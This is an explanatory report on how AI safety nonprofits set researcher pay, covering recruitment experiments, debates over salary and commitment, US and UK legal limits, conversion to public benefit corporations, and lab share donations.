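*Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) describes the Mexican experiment that also produced the elasticity estimate of about 2. The government wanted to hire 350 people to improve public services in poor and often violent areas. It advertised 5,000 pesos a month at 65 recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at 41 others. All 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam covering intelligence, personality and motivation for public service.

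The higher salary attracted better applicants on every measure. According to *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, a summary by J-PAL, a research center that specializes in such experiments, they scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the intelligence test and had earned 22 percent more in their previous jobs. They also scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on public service motivation, so the extra money showed no sign of attracting less committed people.

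The motivation score has a weakness, though. Applicants knew they were taking an exam for a job, and those who expected 5,000 pesos had more reason to give the answers they thought the government wanted. The experiment also did not measure how well the people hired did their jobs.

Higher pay also made people more willing to take difficult posts. An extra 10 kilometers from home made people 2.7 percentage points less likely to accept at the lower salary and had almost no effect at the higher one. METR has a similar problem with jobs that require weeks inside a lab, which a committed person may still refuse because of the conditions.

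#### Health promoters in Uganda

*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) found the opposite effect on motivation. BRAC, a large development nonprofit, was recruiting women as part-time promoters, who would visit households to give health advice and also sell health products. Promoters' earnings varied widely, so BRAC could truthfully advertise them in different ways. Some leaflets said promoters earned at least 7,000 Ugandan shillings a month (about $2), others said up to 30,000, and others up to 200,000 (about $59).

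Deserranno used these leaflets in two experiments. The first asked 6,845 women what they thought of the job. In the comparison group, 40.3 percent thought it put earning money ahead of helping the community, and the share was 6.9 percentage points higher among women who saw the highest figure. The second experiment offered 4,863 other women a chance to apply. *Financial Incentives as Signals* reports that higher advertised earnings attracted 36 percent more applicants, but women who had previously volunteered in health became less likely to apply.

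The women hired through the leaflets advertising the highest earnings also did worse in the job. After two years, they were about 14 percentage points more likely to have quit than those who had seen the lowest figure. J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that the recruits who had seen the lowest figure did more checks on women before and after birth.

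Some of the women may have quit for reasons that had little to do with motivation. A woman who expected 200,000 shillings and earned far less had a good reason to leave. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) describes the 14-point difference as the effect of a negative surprise about earnings. A nonprofit that pays the salary it advertises would not cause that disappointment.

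#### Health workers in Zambia

When Zambia's government created a new health job in rural areas, Ashraf and colleagues randomly divided 48 districts into two groups. Posters in one group stressed the chance to move up to better-paid jobs such as nurse, while posters in the other stressed serving the community. Neither poster mentioned the salary, which the government had not yet set. The experiment therefore tested the effect of advertising career prospects, which are only partly about money.

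The researchers assessed 1,585 applicants. Those who had seen the career posters had better exam results, averaging 24.8 compared with 23.3. They scored slightly lower on concern for the community, but that difference could easily have been chance. Among the applicants with the best exam results, the two groups did not differ on this measure.

Local panels then hired mainly from the most skilled applicants. All the new workers trained together for a year and received the same career information, so later differences in performance should have come from who was attracted to the job. The workers recruited with career posters made 29 percent more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. The share of young children who were underweight fell by 25 percent in the areas they served, compared with the other areas.

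Ashraf and colleagues explain this result with a model in which able people have better alternatives. An able person who still applies for the health job must care a lot about the community, as in the $500,000 column of the table above. In their model, better career prospects can make the average applicant less committed, so an employer that picks at random may end up with less committed staff. But an employer that hires the most able applicants gets staff who are more able than those it would hire without the better prospects, and just as committed.

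#### Why the results differ

Advertised earnings in Uganda varied nearly thirtyfold, and many women probably knew little about the job, so a high figure could change their idea of what the job was for. In Mexico, both salaries were close to applicants' average pay in their last job, 4,276 pesos, so neither would have seemed strange for a government post.

The employers also had different numbers of candidates for each job. Mexico had more than six applicants, and Zambia interviewed almost five. BRAC had only two or three, so its recruiters had little chance to undo the effect of the leaflets by choosing carefully.

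A more recent experiment in Sierra Leone was less encouraging about recruitment. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, by Voors, Humphreys and colleagues, studied workers who advise farmers. Financial incentives and community monitoring both mattered and did little to crowd out other motives, but the researchers reported "no good news" on improving services through recruitment. Money may therefore affect how people work once hired more than it affects who applies.

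### What this means for researchers with lab offers

None of these experiments involved people who could earn hundreds of thousands of dollars elsewhere. The effect sizes probably do not carry over to AI safety, but the reasoning about outside offers does.

Suppose a nonprofit raises its research salary from $350,000 to $420,000. The raise attracts uncommitted people whose best alternative pays between $350,000 and $420,000. It also attracts committed people who would give up $150,000 to work there, if their best alternative pays between $500,000 and $570,000. If other employers pay more for ability, the committed candidates will tend to be more able than the uncommitted ones. Of these new candidates, a nonprofit with good tests of ability should therefore end up hiring mostly the committed ones.

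The raise barely weakens the selection among people choosing between the nonprofit and a typical lab offer. Someone who turns down the $950,000 lab package from the earlier example for $420,000 is still giving up $530,000 a year. They aren't taking the nonprofit job for the money, though they may be taking it for freedom or because they distrust the lab.

The gap is much smaller at the top of Redwood's range, where a researcher earning $850,000 gives up only $100,000 compared with the same lab package. If they expect the lab's shares to lose two thirds of their value, they would value the package at $550,000 and see Redwood as the better-paid choice. Very high cash salaries could thus attract people who just want less financial risk, so a funder has more reason to worry about whom the salary attracts at $850,000 than at $420,000.

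If an applicant's best alternative is a university job at $250,000, accepting $350,000 from a nonprofit doesn't show how committed they are. The nonprofit would have to offer less than $250,000 to test that. A salary that low would also deter applicants with better offers, unless the nonprofit set each person's salary according to their alternatives.

The Ugandan result suggests that nonprofits should be careful about how they present pay. An engineer who has never heard of METR and sees a $500,000 salary before learning about its work may conclude that the job is mainly about money. Someone already working on safety at Anthropic is unlikely to make that mistake. An advertisement aimed at outsiders should probably explain the work before mentioning the salary.

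### The dispute among effective altruists

Members of the effective altruism movement, which includes many AI safety staff and donors, have argued over high salaries on their online forum. One critic objected to organizations regularly paying over $150,000, or more than 120 percent of the market rate. The critic thought salaries should at least cover the needs of employees and their families, and accepted that higher pay attracts able people who would otherwise do less useful work. But the critic worried that beyond some point it would also attract people who made worse decisions about research and hiring.

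In technical AI safety, the critic's two thresholds now lead to opposite conclusions. METR's lowest research salary is almost twice $150,000, but its highest is far below Anthropic's average cost per employee.

The main reply was that accepting low pay doesn't show that someone shares an organization's aims. Many people in the wider nonprofit world would take a modest salary but have little interest in the movement's approach of comparing causes and choosing the most effective. Some of the movement's most dedicated members would not work for low pay. The critic doubted that many people would want a modestly paid job on a cause as unusual as AI safety if they could earn the same working on climate change. The other side answered that such people do apply, often with only a shallow understanding of the movement.

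The person who made this reply had also studied the psychology of effective altruism. In a sample of the general public, willingness to give to others correlated only weakly (about 0.24) with wanting to help in the most effective way. If both traits follow a bell curve, someone from the more generous half of the population has about a 58 percent chance of being in the more effectiveness-minded half, compared with 50 percent for someone chosen at random. Willingness to accept a low salary would be an even less reliable guide, because it also depends on a person's finances.

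Another participant objected that 0.24 is a fairly large correlation by the standards of personality research. The researchers had also chosen their survey questions partly because the answers predicted interest in effective altruism, which could have made the correlation too high or too low. The participant still accepted that being willing to take a lower salary was not the same as sharing the movement's values.

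A stronger point on the critic's side was that applicants can learn to sound like effective altruists in an interview, which gets easier as more people find out how effective altruists talk. Taking a pay cut is harder to fake, so it could add useful evidence even if it is unreliable alone. The reply was that deliberate fakers are a smaller problem than sincere people who persuade themselves that their own projects are effective. There is little reason to think that people who accept low salaries do this less.

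This seems right for research jobs. A researcher who takes a large pay cut to work on a favorite theory may be harder to redirect than one who joined partly for the money. The critic's argument is more persuasive about whoever runs an organization, because that person chooses its aims and can pursue growth or status at the expense of its work. In a related discussion about AI safety, someone who wanted to hire competitive, status-seeking researchers also treated the two roles differently. They were happy for existing organizations to recruit these researchers but did not want funders to give the researchers money to start new organizations.

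### Dario Amodei's worry about new hires

The same concern came up at Anthropic in August 2026. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had expressed concern that new people were joining for the money rather than the mission. The report covered this in one sentence, attributed to an unnamed source. It did not quote Amodei, say how many employees he was concerned about or describe anything they had done.

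The Next Web reported that many people online found the complaint funny. A company that reportedly pays more than any other lab should expect some applicants to be motivated by pay.

If the report is accurate, the head of a lab with a strong public mission believes high pay has changed who applies. That does not show that he is right, or that the new employees do worse work. Anthropic had also become much better known, which would bring in a wider range of applicants even at the old salaries. Axios noted that top researchers also change jobs for computing power, influence and freedom to pursue their own technical approach.

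*Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for experienced software engineers, who could gain far more from their shares after a listing. A nonprofit that raises its salaries to $420,000 still offers no chance of such a gain, so anyone who joined Anthropic mainly to become rich has little reason to apply to METR.

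### Other ways to judge commitment

Low pay affects every employee for as long as they stay, while an interview or a test affects only candidates. A nonprofit that can judge commitment in some other way does not need to keep salaries low to screen for it. No one appears to have compared these methods in AI safety, so a nonprofit has to judge them mostly by how easily applicants could fake commitment and which good candidates would be put off.

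#### Interviews

Anthropic interviews applicants about their values. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that one applicant had to say how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Interviewers also ask about a moral dilemma the applicant has faced. Anthropic does not negotiate pay, so it cannot learn about applicants' motives from how hard they bargain.

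Another candidate wrote online that they had honestly said they would not be happy about the stock, and that the interviewer had not seemed to like the answer. An interviewer who marks down such answers may select people who are better at hiding what they want. Preparation makes this worse, since anyone can now read about the stock question in the news, and Fore reports that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on coaching.

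A nonprofit could instead ask about past decisions, such as a time when the candidate gave up money or credit to help a project. It could then check the story with someone who was there.

#### Work tests

A nonprofit can use a work test to see whether a candidate chooses research well. Critics of high pay care about this skill, and offering a low salary does not reveal it. The nonprofit might describe five projects, give the candidate a budget for one, and ask them to defend their choice. It could then present new evidence against that project and see whether they change their mind. An AI model could write a good answer for the candidate, so the nonprofit should hold at least part of the test in person.

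Someone who only wants the salary may still do the job well. Their motives matter less if they can recognize important work and do it well, at least while the nonprofit's managers agree with their choices.

#### Trial periods

A paid trial of several weeks is harder to fake than a test, and shows how someone behaves when a project goes badly. It suits people between jobs, but a researcher with $5.4 million in unvested lab shares, as in the earlier example, is unlikely to resign for a trial that may not lead to a job.

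Training programs can serve as trials for junior people. Mentors at MATS, for example, see how fellows work over several months. Someone who could earn $350,000 a year gives up about $68,000 by living on the MATS stipend for three months. That is a real sacrifice, but they make it only once, whereas someone on a low salary would make a similar one every year. People with children or debts may still be unable to afford it.

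#### References

Checking a reference takes a nonprofit about an hour and can cover years of behavior. A former manager may know whether the candidate reported results that hurt their own project, or lost interest when the work became dull. Candidates choose their referees, and former colleagues may avoid criticizing them, so the nonprofit learns more by asking specific questions than by hearing general praise. The nonprofit can also look at what the candidate did before the job paid well. Prior volunteering was a useful sign of motivation in Uganda, although people with money and free time find it easier to volunteer.

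#### Voluntary pay cuts

A nonprofit can also offer a competitive salary and let employees take less. This keeps capable people who need the money and saves money when others accept less. In the earlier example, a 20 percent raise for 30 researchers cost $2.1 million a year. If ten of them chose to stay at $350,000, the nonprofit would save $700,000. Employees who would rather choose the cause themselves can take the full salary and donate part of it.

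Voluntary pay cuts work less well as a way to select staff. If managers favor applicants who offer to take less, all applicants will feel pressure to offer, and the nonprofit will again pay low salaries and lose people who can't afford to accept them. To avoid this, the nonprofit could mention the option only after someone has accepted the job, and not tell the managers who decide on promotions whether that person took the cut.

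## Choosing a pay policy within the law

A board that wants to raise pay needs a rule its managers can apply to every offer. Without one, managers negotiate each hire separately, and people doing the same job end up with different salaries. US law sets no general cap on nonprofit pay, but it penalizes insiders who receive more than their work is worth and imposes an extra tax on pay above $1 million.

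The table applies several rules to the 30-researcher nonprofit from the earlier examples. Suppose each researcher could get a lab offer with a base salary of $350,000 and shares worth $600,000 a year. The figures leave out benefits and payroll taxes.

| Pay policy | Yearly wage bill |
|---|---|
| 70 percent of the lab's base salary | $7.35 million |
| The lab's full base salary | $10.5 million |
| Full base salary, plus $100,000 a year to keep ten key people | $11.5 million |
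| Full base salary, with three exceptions at $700,000 | $11.55 million |
| 20 percent above base salary, with ten people giving back the extra | $11.9 million |
| 70 percent of the lab's total compensation | $19.95 million |
| The lab's full total compensation | $28.5 million |

Raising pay from 70 to 100 percent of the base salary costs $3.15 million a year. Counting shares as part of market pay costs four times as much, even if the nonprofit still pays 70 percent of that total.

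### A fixed share of market pay

Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley that runs the online forum LessWrong and a conference venue, pays its staff about 70 percent of what they could earn in industry. The Long-Term Future Fund often uses the same share for its grants. When Lightcone first advertised the rule, it expected salaries to start at $150,000 and was open to paying $315,000 to someone who could earn $450,000 elsewhere.

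Lightcone estimates a person's industry pay from a previous job, a concrete offer or the opinion of people with industry experience. Its chief technology officer had earned over $400,000 before joining and took a salary of about $300,000. In late 2024 the average salary among its core staff was about $190,000.

The rule is easy to explain, but the estimate behind it can be hard to make. One commenter asked about a senior engineer who had no recent offer. Asking for proof would force the engineer to interview at companies they didn't want to join, and they might take one of the jobs. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thought that would be fine, and had encouraged people to look seriously at other options even after offering them a job, so that both sides could be confident in the choice.

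Other commenters argued about whether the discount was fair. One defender compared it to hiring a landscaper who lives next door to plant a hedge between the two gardens. The neighbor wants the hedge too, so it seems fair to pay less than the usual hourly rate. Critics replied that many other people benefit from Lightcone's work, and that its staff shouldn't have to bear so much of the cost. They added that paying people less for sharing the organization's values gives applicants a reason to hide how much they care.

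Some critics also said a nonprofit had no reason to save on salaries because the effective altruism movement had plenty of money. That assumption proved wrong in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed. Lightcone later had to postpone a $1 million interest payment on its venue, and higher salaries would have made that period harder to survive.

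In its December 2025 fundraising appeal, Lightcone said it had not raised salaries for quite a while and that they had fallen below 70 percent of industry pay. If industry pay rises by 10 percent a year and a nonprofit doesn't raise its salaries, they would fall from 70 to 53 percent of that pay in three years. A board that sets salaries at a fixed share of industry pay therefore has to update its estimates every year and find the money for raises.

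Even discounted salaries can look high to donors. During Lightcone's previous fundraiser, a reader suggested that its six core staff halve their pay, which would have saved about $700,000. That was only about a quarter of the $2.9 million or so that Lightcone needed that year, and the cut would have left staff with roughly 35 percent of market pay.

A nonprofit can also pay everyone about the same, whatever they could earn elsewhere. AIM, the charity incubator, has kept its own salaries low and flat, with no increases for seniority or length of service. AIM says this has limited internal arguments over pay and set a frugal example for the charities it starts. But at least three times in 18 months, it lost its preferred candidate over a pay gap of about £5,000 a year.

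An extra £5,000 a year is a small sum to lose a good candidate over. But on a flat scale everyone else would get the same raise, which would cost an organization with 30 staff £150,000 a year. Making an exception for one person would cost much less, but the scale would no longer be flat.

### Matching base salary and allowing exceptions

METR is the clearest example of a nonprofit that roughly matches labs' base salaries but not their equity. This policy works best for people whose other offers include little equity and people who have already made enough money from lab equity.

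Matching also requires a board to pick the right market. MATS used data from Payfactors, a commercial pay database, when it reviewed its salaries, and Kidd considers the results fair and reasonably competitive. Open Philanthropy also used market data, and aimed for pay that was neither the main reason to work there nor the main reason to leave. After someone pointed out that technical researchers at AI safety nonprofits earned more than its benchmarks, Open Philanthropy decided to create a separate pay scale for technical AI safety jobs. In the meantime, it raised the advertised pay for two of them.

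A separate pay scale helps when a whole group of jobs has become more expensive to fill. For one rare candidate, a board may prefer a wide salary range or an explicit exception. OpenAI did something like this when it was still a nonprofit. Its tax forms showed that it paid some researchers more than $1 million, according to *A.I. Researchers Are Making More Than $1 Million, Even at a Nonprofit*, a news story whose opening Lifeboat Foundation copied.

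Exceptions tend to spread once colleagues hear about them. In the table, paying three researchers $700,000 each as exceptions adds $1.05 million to the wage bill. If the other 27 researchers then negotiate 10 percent raises, the nonprofit pays another $945,000, bringing the total to almost twice what the board approved for the exceptions. A board can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what justifies an exception, such as a written lab offer or a job that has been vacant for six months.

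### Retention payments and giving back

A retention payment goes to someone who stays until an agreed date. Meta's offers of shares to departing engineers worked this way because the shares vested over three years. AI safety nonprofits do not appear to have published similar schemes, but they could promise cash on similar terms.

Paying ten key researchers an extra $100,000 a year to stay would cost $1 million, less than half as much as a 20 percent raise for all 30. But the payments would not attract anyone new, and some people would leave soon after receiving the last one. Retention payments make most sense for a project with a clear end date, where losing one person halfway through would delay everyone else. The nonprofit should have the money in hand before promising these payments, because a grant may end before they are due.

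Critics of Lightcone's discount suggested paying market salaries and letting employees donate whatever they don't need. An employee who accepts $70,000 less in salary owes no tax on that amount, but one who takes the full salary and donates $70,000 owes payroll tax on it and may not be able to deduct the whole gift from their income.

The full salary gives the employee a higher starting point when they negotiate pay for their next job. For the nonprofit, the gifts are unreliable income, since an employee may stop giving after having a child or buying a house. A board that adopts this policy should make sure the nonprofit can afford the full salaries even if nobody gives back.

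### Becoming a company

A nonprofit that wants to offer equity needs a company to issue it. Some choose a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019, partly so it could offer equity to staff and raise money from investors.

#### Apollo Research

Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme, meaning that they secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. On January 20, 2026, it announced that it was leaving the nonprofit that had legally hosted it and becoming a public benefit corporation (Apollo Research, 2026). It expected demand for its research and evaluations to grow beyond what a nonprofit could serve. It also thought AI safety would become a large market, and planned to sell tools for monitoring AI agents, starting with coding agents.

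Apollo did not mention hiring, salaries or equity among its reasons for leaving the nonprofit sector. It can now offer shares to staff, which may help it recruit, but the change is not evidence that it left because of the pay gap.

Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for the *AI 2027* forecast. The board had three seats at the time, so Kokotajlo held a third of the votes. His share would fall to a fifth if the board grew to five, before a second mission director joined. Apollo did not say that mission directors could veto a decision, so they may have to persuade some of the other directors.

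Apollo also hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to take into the new company, then bought that property from the nonprofit at the firm's valuation. This protects donors, because their grants paid for much of the work. Apollo planned to give the remaining nonprofit funds to related causes, such as research on scheming, but had not settled the details. It said it had been telling foundations since 2023 that it might become a company.

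Philanthropists gain something from this arrangement. Investors now pay for the product team, and the nonprofit has received money for the intellectual property. Research grants may also fund more work if staff accept shares in place of some salary.

But Apollo expects philanthropy to keep paying for some of its research and governance, and those grants could now increase the value of investors' shares. Apollo also hopes to sell products to companies at the frontier of AI agents, some of which may be companies whose models it evaluates. A funder could limit its grants to research that Apollo publishes, or ask for shares in return for its money. US foundations can give grants to companies, but must check that the money goes to charitable work.

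#### Luthien

Luthien, a much smaller organization, became a PBC mainly to move faster. It had joined Seldon Lab, a San Francisco startup program that accepts only for-profit companies. It was still waiting for the US government to approve its tax-deductible status, and it found that grants arrived too slowly for the market it wanted to influence. Like Apollo, it did not mention pay.

Luthien's safeguards are weaker because they protect the mission from investors but not from the founders. Its charter allows for a director chosen by a separate "mission guardian", but the founders have postponed the appointment and set no deadline. The founders' shares carry seven times the usual votes, so they would keep a majority of the votes even if they owned only 13 percent of the company.

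Luthien registered in Delaware, where directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty. A philanthropist who gave a grant to the earlier nonprofit but owns no shares could not.

#### How far startup shares close the gap

A small company may not be able to match a lab's offer with shares. Suppose a newly formed PBC is worth $100 million and wants to give a researcher shares worth $600,000 a year for four years. That would take 2.4 percent of the company. Ten such grants would take 24 percent, more than many startups set aside for all their staff.

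A more typical grant of 0.5 percent would be worth $125,000 a year on paper. If the company's value grew to $1 billion without it issuing more shares, the whole grant would be worth $5 million. If the company failed, the grant would be worth nothing. That could appeal to an engineer who wants the chance of a large gain, but it's a poor substitute for salary if they have a mortgage. And an organization whose work has no paying customers has little to offer investors, whatever its legal form.

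### What nonprofits offer instead of money

Sanders and Schneier want universities and mission-driven labs to compete on freedom, recognition and public purpose instead of joining a bidding war. They cite research showing that people accept salaries about 20 percent lower for industry jobs that let them publish. If the same held between a lab and a nonprofit, freedom to publish would make up for $70,000 of a $350,000 salary, or $190,000 of a $950,000 package. That would not cover the full pay gap with the lab in the example, and the freedom would be worth less if the lab also let its safety researchers publish.

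They argue more broadly that science depends on teams. They cite a study of papers from 1900 to 2011 that found larger collaborations had more impact, and conclude that money does more good when spent on building institutions than on a few stars. They would raise pay for graduate students and junior researchers and limit increases for prominent professors.

The evidence on teams doesn't settle how much a nonprofit should pay its most senior people. A large team may need one person with rare experience, and the study doesn't show how well the team would do without them. Sanders and Schneier also cite a model, based on nearly seven million papers, in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry the following year than ten-year veterans with average citations. That supports their advice to pay junior researchers more, but it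 is weaker support for holding down senior pay.

Freedom to choose a research topic can also attract candidates, especially researchers whose lab would reassign them when its priorities changed. Offering it costs the nonprofit no money, but a restricted grant may not cover the topic a candidate has in mind, so the nonprofit should check its funding before promising this freedom.

Labs have much more computing power, but a nonprofit can promise each researcher a computing budget to spend as they see fit. A $100,000 raise leaves someone in California with about $50,000 after tax, while a computing budget of the same size can be spent in full. For a researcher whose main frustration is waiting for experiments to run, the budget could be the better offer.

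Some nonprofits can also make it easier for foreign researchers to work in the United States. Companies that want to hire someone on an H-1B visa, the main visa for skilled workers, usually have to enter an annual lottery. Universities and qualifying nonprofit research organizations are exempt and can apply at any time of year. A qualifying safety nonprofit could therefore hire an engineer whom a lab had entered in the lottery without success.

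Exemption from the H-1B lottery helps a nonprofit less when it recruits top researchers, because labs can often hire them on the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, which has no lottery. An engineer hired under the exemption may also have to enter the lottery later to join a company. A nonprofit that becomes a public benefit corporation usually loses its exemption. In September 2025 the US government added a $100,000 charge to many new H-1B petitions for people abroad, initially for one year, and nonprofits have no general exemption from it.

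### Reasonable pay under US law

The main US rule on nonprofit pay, section 4958 of the tax code, penalizes insiders who receive more from a nonprofit than their work is worth. It covers public charities and some other nonprofits, but not private foundations, which have their own rules.

#### Who counts as an insider

Insiders are people who have been able to substantially influence the nonprofit in the past five years, and their close relatives. Voting board members, chief executives and finance chiefs count automatically. The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Technical Guide TG 65* (2024), written for the US tax authority's staff, lists other signs of influence, including having founded the organization, controlling much of its budget or running a large part of its work. The rule usually would not cover an ordinary researcher who takes no part in managing the nonprofit, but it would probably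 cover a founder who leads its biggest research team.

Section 4958 also has an exception for first contracts. It generally does not apply to a fixed salary that a nonprofit negotiates with a chief executive recruited from outside, because that person had no influence over the nonprofit at the time. A board therefore has to be more careful when it gives an existing chief executive a raise.

#### How much is reasonable

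Pay is reasonable if it is what similar organizations would ordinarily pay for similar work in similar circumstances. The IRS's *Intermediate sanctions* guidance counts almost everything the person receives, including bonuses, severance and deferred pay, so a board cannot make an excessive package reasonable by keeping the base salary low.

Suppose a nonprofit pays its chief executive $900,000 and the IRS concludes that $700,000 would have been reasonable. The executive owes a 25 percent tax on the extra $200,000, or $50,000, and must repay the $200,000 with interest. If they don't repay it in time, they owe a further tax of 200 percent of the excess, or $400,000. Board members who knowingly and willfully approved the payment can together owe 10 percent of the excess, up to $20,000 per transaction.

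#### How a board can protect itself

A board can avoid most of this risk by following a procedure described in the IRS's *Rebuttable presumption*. Under this procedure, people with no conflict of interest approve the pay in advance, rely on suitable data about comparable jobs, and record their reasons at the time. The IRS must then presume that the pay is reasonable unless it has evidence strong enough to outweigh the board's data. The law does not require boards to follow this procedure.

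The data can include pay at companies as well as nonprofits. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) also accepts independent salary surveys and written offers from similar institutions competing for the same person. Nonprofits with yearly income below $1 million need figures from only three comparable organizations. The board must finish its record within 60 days of the decision or by its next meeting, whichever is later, and the record must explain any salary outside the range in the data.

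In an example from the regulations, a university relies on pay data that are too broad. It sets its president's pay at $600,000 after reading a national survey in which presidents earn between $100,000 and $700,000. (These dollar figures replace symbolic amounts in the regulations.) The survey does not separate large universities from small ones, so it does not justify the decision. A survey that separated them would have supported $275,000, because presidents of comparable universities in the area earned $200,000 to $300,000.

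An AI safety nonprofit would be making a mistake if it justified its chief executive's salary with a headline about the highest pay in AI. It could reasonably compare its head of evaluations with someone who runs a similar team at a lab, but comparing its chief executive with that of a lab employing thousands would be much harder to defend. If the lab package includes shares, a cautious board would use their value on the day of the offer, because a later rise in the share price is weak evidence of what the job was worth.

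Under the regulations, the presumption can also cover retention payments and bonuses whose amounts are not yet known. Suppose a board has data showing that $800,000 would be reasonable for its research director. It can approve a salary of $600,000 and a bonus of up to $200,000, and the presumption can cover the whole package from the start.

### The tax on pay above $1 million

Section 4960 imposes a separate 21 percent tax on nonprofit pay above $1 million a year, whether or not the pay is reasonable. A nonprofit that pays a researcher $1.2 million owes $42,000, even if a lab would have paid far more. The employer owes the tax, so a funder who supports such a salary may end up paying the tax too.

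The tax used to apply only to a nonprofit's five highest-paid employees each year and to anyone who had been in that group in any year since 2017. A law passed in July 2025 extended it to any employee, for tax years beginning after December 31, 2025. The IRS's *Notice of Intent to Issue Regulations Under Section 4960* (2026) states that former employees who left before the change remain exempt if they were never in the top five.

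A nonprofit that pays ten researchers $1.5 million each now owes $1.05 million in tax. Under the old rule, it would have owed $525,000 if only five of them had ever been in the top group. The change makes no difference to most AI safety nonprofits, whose salaries are well below $1 million. The IRS (2026) also plans exceptions for people who volunteer at a nonprofit while working for a related company.

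The tax could still affect nonprofits that try to match a lab's total compensation. A nonprofit that matched the $950,000 package in the earlier example would not owe it. But if the lab's shares then tripled and the nonprofit matched the new total of $2.15 million, it would owe $241,500 a year for each researcher, about a fifth of the $1.2 million raise.

The timing of retention payments also affects the tax. If a researcher earns $600,000 a year and receives a $600,000 retention payment after three years, their pay in the third year is $1.2 million and the nonprofit owes $42,000 in tax. If the nonprofit instead pays $200,000 of the retention money each year, the researcher's pay never exceeds $800,000 and the nonprofit owes no tax. Some large severance payments also trigger the tax.

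A nonprofit can't avoid the tax by splitting someone's pay with a company it controls. Section 4960 adds together what the nonprofit and its related organizations pay, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025), so someone who gets $700,000 from a nonprofit and $500,000 from its subsidiary is over the threshold. A nonprofit that keeps a linked company to offer equity should find out how that equity will count before promising any.

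### UK charities

British law has no direct equivalent of the $1 million tax and no general cap on charity salaries. In England and Wales, a charity's trustees set staff pay and must do so in the charity's interests. Trustees usually serve unpaid and need specific authority to be paid for that role, so a charity's founder may have to choose between sitting on its board and drawing a salary. Charities that prepare full accounts report how many employees earn more than £60,000, in bands of £10,000, but usually don't name them. A British charity can therefore pay one researcher far more than the others and get less publicity for it than an American nonprofit would.

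### What happens when salaries become public

Donors can use a nonprofit's Form 990 to check how it spends their money, but the form does not show what the people listed could have earned elsewhere. A $400,000 salary may look extravagant to a small donor even if the researcher turned down an offer of $950,000. Some donors who favor higher nonprofit pay in principle are still uneasy about charities that pay fully competitive salaries. A nonprofit that relies on many small donors has more reason to explain its pay policy publicly than one with a single large funder who understands the market.

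Staff can use the forms to compare their employer's pay with that of others. Kidd published the pay data from AI safety nonprofits partly to encourage fair policies. An employee who finds that a similar organization pays more has a good argument for a raise. But the forms come out late, so when salaries are rising quickly, they can make an employer look more generous than it is.

Boards use the same forms to show that their own pay is reasonable. This can push salaries up, because if every nonprofit pays a little more than the average of its peers, the average rises each year even if no lab has raised its offers. A board can guard against this by also checking whether candidates turn down its offers.

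Journalists also read the forms. The story about OpenAI's researchers cited its tax filings as evidence that universities and governments could never match private-sector pay. A nonprofit that pays someone $850,000 should expect similar coverage and be ready to explain what the person does and why the job is worth that much. The board's written record can help, since it already contains the comparison with other employers.

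A PBC does not file a Form 990, so a nonprofit that becomes one stops reporting its leaders' pay publicly. Staff may welcome the privacy, but outside donors can no longer see how much of the budget goes to those leaders. A philanthropist who still funds the company's research can ask for salary figures as a condition of the grant.

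## Relying on lab employees' share wealth to pay salaries

A nonprofit can't offer its staff shares, but lab employees can donate theirs, and the nonprofit can use the proceeds to pay salaries. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could make such gifts a major source of money for AI safety. Very little of that money has reached nonprofits so far, and its value depends on Anthropic's share price. A board that raises pay because it expects these gifts needs to know how much is likely to arrive, when, and what would happen to its payroll if the shares fell.

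### How a lab share becomes a salary

Once their shares have vested, employees can give some to a donor-advised fund. If they have held the shares for more than a year, they can usually deduct the full market value from their taxable income, within limits, and nobody pays tax on the increase in price. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that Anthropic works with providers of these funds, such as Daffy, and matches employees' gifts with shares of its own.

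The matching shares are Class N shares, which have no votes. According to Anthropic's prospectus, they otherwise have the same rights as the shares the public can buy, and they generally convert into those shares when the holder sells to an unrelated buyer. A charity should therefore be able to sell them at the market price.

After the lock-up, the donor-advised fund can sell the shares and hold cash. The employee then recommends a grant, either to a nonprofit or to a funder such as Coefficient Giving or Longview, which chooses the nonprofits. A direct grant can arrive within weeks, but the nonprofit has to persuade many donors one at a time. A large funder can combine donors' gifts into a multi-year grant, but it needs staff to investigate each proposal.

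Most Anthropic shareholders face a lock-up of up to 180 days, which would end on May 17, 2027, or sooner if Anthropic has reported its first-quarter results. If an employee then took a month to choose a funder, and the funder took three more months to approve a grant, the nonprofit would get the money in September. If hiring took another three months, the new researcher would start at the end of 2027. The wait could be much longer, because donor-advised funds have no minimum yearly payout.

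Some employees have been able to give sooner. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI sold billions of dollars of shares in tender offers while the companies were private. For years OpenAI did not let staff donate their shares, but *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* (Field, 2025) reported that the company had told current and former employees they could now do so.

When Anthropic was worth about $60 billion, Manifund's *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* suggested another way to avoid the wait. An employee would give $25,000 of stock, and Anthropic would add $75,000. A second donor with cash would take over the financial interest in the stock, and MATS would receive $100,000 immediately.

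Anthropic's value at its listing was 25 times higher than at the time of the sale. Even after allowing for the new shares Anthropic issued in between, MATS would have received far more by waiting. But it would have had to pay for its next cohorts some other way, and the shares could have become worthless, which is a risk a nonprofit can't take if it needs the money for next month's payroll.

### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

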